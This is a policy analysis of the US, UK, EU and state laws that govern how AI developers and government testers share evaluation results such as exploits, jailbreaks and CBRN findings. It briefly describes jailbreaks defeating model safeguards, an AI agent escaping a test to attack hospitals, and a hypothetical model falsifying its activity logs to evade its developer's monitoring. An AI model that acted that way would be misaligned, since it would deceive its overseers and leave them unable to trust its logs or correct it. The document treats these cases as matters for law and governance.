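The lapses may have done less harm than industry groups feared. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first one had a limited effect on sharing. Even with the Act in force, the government's automated system for exchanging indicators lost 65% of its participants after a peak in 2020, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026). That system is only one channel, and companies may have moved to others. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger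 response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. The companies and the FBI did work together on it, but they might have done so without the Act. A more immediate problem for GOLD EAGLE is that companies must decide whether to join when its legal protection may expire within weeks.

### Which parts of an evaluation qualify?

Congress wrote the Act with attacks on computer systems in mind, so it fits some parts of an evaluation result much better than others.

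| Part of the result | Does the Act cover sharing it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw in the remote-access program and the exploit | Probably | They describe a vulnerability and how to exploit it |
| A rule that blocks the attack | Probably | It is a defensive measure |
| The route that testers used to reach a developer's model weights | Probably | It shows how to break into the company's network |
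| The full transcripts | In part | Only some passages are necessary to describe the flaw |
| The safeguard weakness | Unclear | A model's safeguards may not be a security control |
| The score of nine out of twelve | Probably not | It does not identify a particular flaw or attack |
| The advice to postpone the release | No | It is a business decision |
| A biological capability score | Probably not | It does not concern the security of a computer system |

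The safeguard weakness is the hardest to classify. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* gives the legal definition of a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A jailbreak, which makes a model ignore its safeguards, resembles this but may not qualify, because the law treats security controls as protections for information systems and the information in them. A safeguard that blocks hacking requests mainly protects other people's systems, and one that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't protect a computer. Congress also excluded conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, and some jailbreaks may do no more than that.

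A developer has a good argument that the Act covers a warning about a jailbreak that lets a user make the model attack real networks. The argument is weak if the jailbreak only produces advice on growing a virus, even though a rival developer would fix both problems in much the same way.

The developer could split its warning in two, sharing the flaw, the exploit and the blocking rule under the Act, and the scores and biological findings under the Forum's agreement. Forum members have agreed to share such scores and findings, but without the Act's immunity from lawsuits or its antitrust exemption. The House's defence bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but this would do little to cover biological results unless Congress also widened the definition of an indicator.

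### When does cooperation between rivals become illegal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal charges, and their customers can sue for three times their losses. Where the 2015 Act does not apply, a court usually judges an exchange of information by its effects on competition. A developer that tells a rival which prompt defeated its safeguards, and suggests the rival test its own, helps the rival make a safer product without raising prices. If the developer also shares its launch date and prices, the two companies could use the exchange to avoid competing.

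In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They reasoned that technical details of threats differ greatly from prices and business plans. Later that year the Justice Department told CyberPoint, a company planning a platform for exchanging threat data, that it did not intend to challenge the project. The Forum's members could ask for a similar advance opinion on sharing biological findings.

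However, the 2014 statement does not discuss agreements to delay a product. It also relied partly on the two agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Companies therefore have less official guidance than before, at a time when, according to Protect Democracy, leading AI developers are calling for a collective slowdown.

Agreeing to delay a release is much riskier than sharing a warning. Two developers who learn that their models share a dangerous weakness may each decide independently to postpone release, but if they promise each other to wait, they are jointly keeping products off the market. The 2015 Act would not protect them, because it does not permit boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive planning.

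Good intentions may not protect developers much either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A court might be more lenient toward a two-week delay while developers fix one shared weakness than toward a general slowdown, but developers could not be sure of that. An official's informal request would not guarantee that the delay was lawful, because courts have held that tacit government approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful.

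### Should Congress widen the protection?

A developer has clear legal protection, at least until 11 December, when it warns a rival about a software flaw, but almost none when it warns that its model may help someone make a pathogen, even though that danger may be greater. Congress could remove this difference by protecting warnings about specified CBRN dangers and safeguard weaknesses. Company lawyers could then approve these warnings in hours, and smaller developers without large legal departments could take part more easily.

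The record of the 2015 Act suggests that legal protection alone would not persuade companies to share. They may still prefer to keep an embarrassing weakness private, or doubt that the other side will share in return. A wider law would therefore help mainly by removing a reason to refuse.

Critics of an antitrust exemption could point to the American car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to avoid competing, and of agreeing to delay installing some devices. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could likewise use safety meetings to agree on when to launch, or to describe a newcomer's model as too dangerous to sell. If the law also exempted their exchanges from public-records requests, outsiders would struggle to find out.

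Anything that looks like immunity for AI companies also faces political resistance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department houses GOLD EAGLE, told a House committee in September that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*). He was talking about harm from AI products, and a law could protect a warning without excusing the harm that prompted it. But a developer might try to stretch the protection, for example by arguing that a victim cannot use the warning as evidence of what the company knew.

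A narrow law could reduce these risks by covering descriptions of a danger and its repair but not prices, customers or launch dates. It could require developers to copy a government office on each warning and keep a record that antitrust officials can inspect. The Defense Production Act provides a precedent for such supervision. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing companies coordinate medical supplies. Officials oversaw the cooperation, and the companies received an antitrust defence for actions within the approved plan.

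Congress could also require developers to offer the same warning to any company whose model is likely to have the weakness, whether or not it belongs to the Forum. This would make it harder for established companies to use warnings against newcomers, but each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

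## Can evaluation results be shared with another country's government?

The faulty remote-access program in the hypothetical cyber test probably has customers outside the United States. A British power company that uses it would be in as much danger as an American one, so CAISI would have good reason to warn UK AISI. CAISI could probably email the score, but classification might prevent it from sharing the paragraph on regional blackouts, and export controls might cover the exploit.

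### How UK AISI gets its models

Britain is not home to any major AI developer, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies heavily on models from American companies. It cannot compel anyone to provide one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes access before release as dependent on developers' goodwill. AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary and, according to its website, include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In 2025, the British government also published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which set out general aims and are not legally binding.

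The institute can learn a lot about a company under these terms. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company used the researchers' findings to change its defences.

CAISI and UK AISI have tested the same models, including Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026 as a version of its most capable model with strong safeguards. If UK AISI does not take part in a CAISI test, it can see the transcripts only if CAISI's agreement with the developer allows it. The same rule applies to American agencies other than CAISI.

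UK AISI still publishes evaluation results, although its American counterpart has stopped. In April it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The week after Anthropic announced the model, the UK government shared the main finding with business leaders in an open letter. It also warned them that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, where previously they had doubled every eight.

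The Zero Energy results came out on 1 December, about three months after GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". In context, this probably refers to abilities that the test did not bring out. It is not evidence that the institute held back a worse result.

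### British secrecy rules

UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. A person who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. For information about defence or international relations, prosecutors generally have to show that the disclosure was damaging. They don't have to prove damage separately if the information would be likely to help somebody commit a crime. A tester who leaked an exploit could therefore break the Act even if nobody had classified it.

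The Act does not stop officials from sending results to CAISI as part of their duties, but it can apply to people outside government. If UK AISI gives a finding in confidence to a developer's employee in London, that employee may commit a crime by passing it on in a way that damages defence or international relations. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying. Under the 2023 Act, someone who passes a developer's trade secrets to a foreign power without authority can go to prison for up to 14 years.

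Britain classifies government information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Everything the government creates or receives is at least Official, so a developer's confidential test results take that label when they arrive. British officials do not have to establish that the government owns or produced the information, which US officials must do before classifying it. The label applies only to the government's copy, so the company can keep using its own.

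The public can request UK AISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The institute may withhold even unclassified information if this is necessary to safeguard national security. It could use this exemption to protect an elicitation method, whereas CAISI might have to classify the method to protect it. Another exemption covers information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests. Unlike the American exemption for business secrets, it can apply to a score that the government's own testers produced.

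Both British exemptions require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure, and a requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner. Information from the intelligence services has stronger protection because officials can withhold it without weighing the public interest. This would cover anything from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

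### Sending classified results to an ally

To give Britain a classified result, an American official needs a security agreement between the two governments, which has existed since 1961, and a decision to release that particular information. For classified military information, the official must find that the release serves American interests and that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does. If the paragraph on regional blackouts draws on NSA intelligence, CAISI cannot make this decision alone.

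Deciding what to share with Britain is much quicker if the report's writers mark which paragraphs may go there. Otherwise someone has to ask each contributing agency. Britain must protect the material it receives and may not pass it to a third country without American consent, so UK AISI could not simply forward a paragraph to its Canadian counterpart.

Sharing nuclear weapons information with another government requires separate authority under the Atomic Energy Act. The United States and Britain have exchanged such information since 1958 under an agreement about their weapons programmes. That agreement might cover results from testing a commercial AI model, but officials would have to check.

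A British evaluation result can become more secret when it reaches the United States. Under Executive Order 13526, American officials can classify information that a foreign government supplies in confidence, and leaking such information is presumed to damage national security. An official could therefore classify a transcript from UK AISI more easily than the same transcript from a developer. UK AISI would be wise to report a safeguard weakness to the developer before sharing it with an American agency, so that the developer's engineers do not have to wait for the agency to release it.

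### Which parts of a result are export-controlled?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control American goods, software and technology that have civilian and military uses. Emailing controlled technology to London can be an export, and so can discussing it with a foreign person in San Francisco. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

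Suppose a British engineer and a Chinese engineer work for a developer in California on temporary visas. If both read the same controlled laboratory procedure, export rules count this as an export to Britain and an export to China, and the developer may need a licence for one but not the other. This does not apply to foreign citizens with permanent residence in the United States.

"Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Published information is generally exempt. No rule specifically covers AI evaluation results, so the classification below is an estimate.

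| Part of the result | Is it controlled technology? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for growing a listed pathogen | Probably, if unpublished | It explains how to produce a controlled item |
| The exploit, with an explanation of how to build it | Possibly | Some rules cover technology for developing intrusion software |
| The transcripts | In part | Only some passages contain such details |
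| The elicitation method | Unclear | It may count if the model itself is a controlled item |
| The safeguard weakness | Probably not | It usually describes a fault in a commercial product |
| The score | Probably not | Nobody can build or use a weapon with it |
| The advice to postpone the release | No | It contains no technical information |

The rules on intrusion software exempt reports of a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. CAISI or the developer could therefore tell a foreign software maker about the flaw. Sending the exploit to UK AISI for research might not fit this exemption, but the regulations also have standing exceptions for some exports by American agencies and to friendly governments. For an ally like Britain, the main obstacle may be a delay of some days while lawyers work out which exception applies.

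A foreign tester might want a copy of a model's weights to run its own tests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration created a control for them, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025. Rozenshtein adds that a model's answers might also count as technology if they are necessary to develop or use a controlled item. On that theory, a transcript with a working attack could count as an export each time a foreign user received it.

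### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model with looser safeguards for selected customers. The order covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Protect Democracy says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

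The bureau used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company that it now needs a licence without first making a public rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and section 744.22 of the export regulations covers exports that could reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

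The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them too. It had also seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

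David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave a different account. As Rozenshtein relates it, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The two sides may have disagreed about the same evidence, or the government may have had evidence it did not share. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Commerce did not publish a technical finding.

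Four members of Congress asked for one on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem. In July, the head of the export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials who want to restrict a model can therefore act on a test result very quickly, while the company that has to repair the model may still get only a verbal account.

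On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June that ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

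UK AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and a minister told the House of Lords that it had also had early access to Mythos. The order did not take away those results, but it applied to foreign persons everywhere, which in export law includes foreign governments. UK AISI would therefore have needed a licence to run either model again. Without one, it could not have checked whether the alleged jailbreak worked or whether a repair had stopped it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American, so British staff at those organisations may have regained access before the British government did.

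The legal basis was weak in places. Commerce had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights. *Harvard Law Review* expects Commerce to reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. The regulations give this reply little support, because they exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

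A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think Commerce could already control it. If a court agreed that it could not, foreign testers who use a model over the internet would be fairly safe from another such order, but those who hold a copy of the weights would not.

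### Does the US framework block foreign testers?

Conner asked in *Lawfare* in October whether the voluntary review framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The public text of Executive Order 14409 does not prohibit this. If UK AISI counts as one of the order's "trusted partners", it has to wait until the US government's 30 days are over, and American officials have a say in whether it gets the model at all. Otherwise, the order has no rule about sharing with UK AISI. The framework might have one, but the government has refused to release it.

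In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

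Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The company said the model was available only to some American organisations. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency received the older Mythos 5 that month, after long talks, but not Mythos 5.1. OpenAI did let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, so the American policy did not shut the institute out completely.

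On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

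The public rules don't prevent a developer from giving UK AISI a model, and officials have apparently not objected since October. But a request to wait can do nearly as much harm as a ban. If the American review takes its full 30 days and the developer launches on day 31, British testers get the model at the same time as customers, too late to help fix a safeguard weakness before release.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require it of companies that sell in Britain, but it would not override an American export order, and a developer subject to both might choose not to sell in Britain. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of leaving this to commercial contracts. A guarantee that covered government testers and set a maximum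 delay would have helped UK AISI in both June and September, if the American government had honoured it.

### The network of institutes

UK AISI has coordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. According to a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), its ten members include the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and it works on the science of AI evaluation. The network is suitable for sharing published scores, general test designs and lessons about what makes a test unreliable.

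The network is a poor channel for sharing an exploit or a pathogen procedure. Membership does not override developers' contracts, each country's export laws or the rules on classified material. An American official has to decide separately which countries may see a classified finding, so a report that Canada may see could be withheld from Kenya. Joint meetings would therefore tend to cover only what the member under the strictest limits may see.

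Two governments can agree to share more. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information on frontier AI risks and capabilities, and they will explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Britain and Norway followed in November with a plan to exchange knowledge of advanced AI's risks, and to share good practice in cyber testing through their national cybersecurity agencies. These agencies are used to handling secrets, so they could exchange more sensitive findings than the institutes can. However, the plan with Norway is only a statement of intent and does not by itself allow anyone to release a classified or contractually confidential result.

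### The US–China channel

The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported the plan that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could carry a short factual warning with enough detail for the other side to recognise the threat, for example an AI agent that has escaped from a test and is attacking hospitals. It could also help keep officials from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack by the other government.

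The channel does not make it legal to send classified evaluation results to China. Export controls are much stricter for China than for Britain, and the June order relied on a rule about military intelligence services there. An American official could probably tell China that Kimi K3's guardrails do not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, because that finding is already public and describes no attack technique. The transcripts could show Moonshot how to repair the model, but Chinese intelligence could also learn from them how to use it for attacks.

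## Which laws require developers to report results, and how do they protect secrets?

Most of the routes described so far depend on a developer's consent. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already make some reporting mandatory, and laws in New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. The four laws mainly require developers to summarize their tests and report incidents quickly, though most kinds of incident count only if somebody has been hurt. None of the laws requires developers to routinely hand over complete evaluation results.

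In the hypothetical cyber test, the developer would have to disclose something about the finding by the model's release, but it would have no clear duty to report the safeguard weakness in the weeks before, when a warning is most useful.

### The four laws compared

| Law | What the developer reports | To whom, and how soon | What it may leave out | Can the public obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
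| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A model report with test results | AI Office, by launch | Only what national security laws require | At most a summary |
| | Serious incidents | AI Office, in 2 to 15 days | No general right to redact | Generally not |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk tests | The public, by launch | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | Yes |
| | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days | No express right to redact | No, only yearly totals |
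| New York RAISE Act | Summaries of risk tests | The public, by launch | As in California | Yes |
| | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services, in 72 hours | No express right to redact | No, only yearly totals |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries of risk tests | The public, by launch | As in California | Yes |
| | Critical safety incidents | Emergency agency and attorney general, in 72 hours | No express right to redact | No, only yearly totals |
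| | An annual audit, from 2028 | The public and both offices, 30 days after the developer receives it | As in California | Yes, redacted |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### The European Union asks for the most

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this group. Developers must test these models, document the tests and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice turns these duties into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic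 and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

A signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must include evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented test, the AI Office would therefore see parts of the transcripts as well as the score. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

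The code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the trade secrets and source code they receive confidential, and to protect national security interests and classified information. They may request only what is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, and can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. A separate EU law lets members of the public request the Commission's documents, with exceptions for public security and commercial interests.

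In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with binding requests for information, which must state their purpose and set a deadline. A developer that gives an incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could demand the rest of the transcripts or test the model. The state laws give the offices that receive reports no comparable routine power, though an attorney general who suspects a violation could seek documents.

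### What the three states require

The state laws share most of their wording, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, and they can do so in a system card.

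The developer must publish the summary before or when it "deploys" the model. Giving the model to a third party for use counts as deployment, but giving CAISI or an outside evaluator access for testing does not. A developer that releases a model to a few trusted partners after the voluntary federal review may therefore have to publish its test summaries by then, months before the public can use the model.

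The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some serious findings. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, but it covers hacking only when the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. The invented model's attack on the switching stations could qualify, but the safeguard weakness might not, because a human user would be directing the model from one conversation to the next.

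A high score is not a "critical safety incident" either. That term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control or theft of weights when either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if no one is harmed, so an incident can happen during a test, unless the testers designed the test to provoke deception.

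California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72-hour period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a New York developer cannot delay the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules, so it could ask for more detail.

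The states do receive some evaluation results privately. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. The summary could reveal a danger in an unreleased model. The offices must restrict who sees these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under state records laws.

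Officials in California and New York may pass incident reports to other parts of government. California officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security, while New York officials may consider them. New York's law keeps a forwarded report exempt from disclosure under the state's own records law, but a federal agency that received a copy would need a FOIA exemption to withhold it.

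California, New York and Illinois will publish yearly reports on incidents without naming the companies. California's first report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. In a year with only one or two incidents, readers may easily guess which company was involved.

### Illinois's audits and the right to speak

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see unredacted material, but the developer can make the auditor read it on the premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same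 publication rules in the final law.

The state therefore has no clear right to the full report. The auditor also checks whether the developer obeyed the law and its own safety policy, which is different from testing the model. An auditor could find that the developer skipped a test it had promised, but might not find that a test it did run was too easy.

California and Illinois also forbid developers from using contracts to silence employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees may tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Only employees have this right, which is close to the right to notify that outside evaluators lack.

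### The federal duty that ended in 2025

The US briefly imposed a wider reporting duty on developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies training the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

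That duty covered test results even if no one had been harmed. The Defense Production Act also restricts publication of information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, so developers had some protection against public release. It set no rules for when officials should return a finding to the developer or warn another company.

### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make review by the National Security Agency (NSA) mandatory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to provide their most capable models, safety tests and deployment plans before a first release or after a substantial change. The NSA would check whether the models pose serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

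The NSA would have 30 days to complete its review and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This gives the NSA a strong reason to finish on time, but a developer could deploy a dangerous model if an understaffed agency didn't complete the review. The regulations would need to pause the deadline while a developer withholds information, or the developer could benefit from answering slowly.

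A full 60-day review would typically last longer than a frontier model stays in the lead. The published accounts, including New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, describe the NSA's access in detail but mention no terms on confidentiality or on returning full results to the developer. Such terms matter more when the review is compulsory, because a developer that distrusts them cannot opt out.

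### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft Great American AI Act in June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would require large developers to report critical safety incidents. It would also establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it. The draft would override state laws on AI development, for three years according to Roll Call.

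In July the two sponsors turned one part of the draft into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, and the theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was injured. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon", so it could cover a model that assists a human hacker.

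Under the bill, developers could redact what they publish, including details of how their safeguards work, but would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. If a developer released a model confidentially for security reasons, it could postpone publishing its report and give it only to the under secretary. That would remove the problem that the state laws create for trusted-partner releases.

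The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor. The assessor would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. The developer therefore could not use a nondisclosure agreement to block the warning. The bill expressly exempts these assessment reports from FOIA, but not incident reports, for which the department would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions.

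Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

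Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump will still be president. It also describes a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell that would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. Depending on its wording, the proposal could require the developer in the invented test to report both main findings before anyone was harmed.

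### A 72-hour deadline and a Secret finding

Suppose CAISI runs the invented cyber test on the developer's servers in January 2027. On Monday 11 January, CAISI's testers and the developer's engineers discover that the model has falsified its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring. The falsification is a critical safety incident under all three state laws because nobody designed the test to provoke it and it makes a catastrophic attack materially more likely. The next day, an official classifies the method as Secret because it matches a tool of a foreign intelligence service. The developer plans to launch the model in the United States and the EU on 25 January.

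| Deadline | What is due | What the developer could probably send |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Incident reports to New York and Illinois | A short statement without the method |
| 25 January | Published summaries for the three states | Summaries with the method redacted |
| 25 January | Model report to the EU's AI Office | A report with the method redacted, if the developer signed the code |
| 26 January | Incident report to California | The same short statement |

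The states require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether internal use was involved. The developer could write, "During a cybersecurity test, the model concealed its actions from our monitoring." It should ask the agency to approve this sentence first, but no law requires the agency to answer within 72 hours or pauses the state's deadline while the agency decides.

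The conflict is much harder to resolve if the existence of the incident is also classified. The states' redaction rules apply to documents that developers publish and include nothing about incident reports. Federal law makes it a crime to give certain defence secrets to people not entitled to them, and it overrides a conflicting state duty. A court would therefore probably excuse the developer from reporting, but only for information that federal law actually protects. If the developer's engineers had discovered the falsified logs by themselves before CAISI's test, the government might have no claim to that knowledge, and the state deadline would still apply.

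California's law also makes an exception where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and the developer. A company with a facility clearance has signed a security agreement that could qualify as such a contract. A nonbinding memorandum with CAISI probably would not, and neither would a secrecy agreement that an employee signed personally. The reporting rules in the engrossed Illinois bill have no such exception.

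A federal agency could also brief a state official who has a clearance, though the developer cannot arrange this alone. Such a briefing might be easier in Illinois, where reports go to an office that handles homeland security, than in New York, where they go to a financial regulator.

In the EU, the code of practice lets signatories redact a model report where national security laws that bind them require it. The AI Act has no such exception for American secrets. If the Commission sent a binding request for the redacted passage, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and an American prosecution. Article 78 would oblige the Commission to protect the passage but would not authorize the developer to send it. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, so the US government could choose to share the passage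 with the Commission. If it does not, the developer's safest course may be to postpone the European launch.

No law settles whether obeying an American secrecy rule excuses an incomplete answer to the European Commission, and none requires US officials to tell a state or the EU when they are withholding information. The states require developers to keep the unredacted version of a published document for five years, but information is classified for ten years by default, so a developer could lawfully destroy its copy before anyone without a clearance was allowed to read it.

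### Do reporting duties make companies write less down?

California's legislature made reporting mandatory because it found that not all developers were voluntarily reporting enough, or doing so consistently. A fixed deadline also helps a safety team that wants to report when executives would rather wait. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is probably much shorter than many companies would choose.

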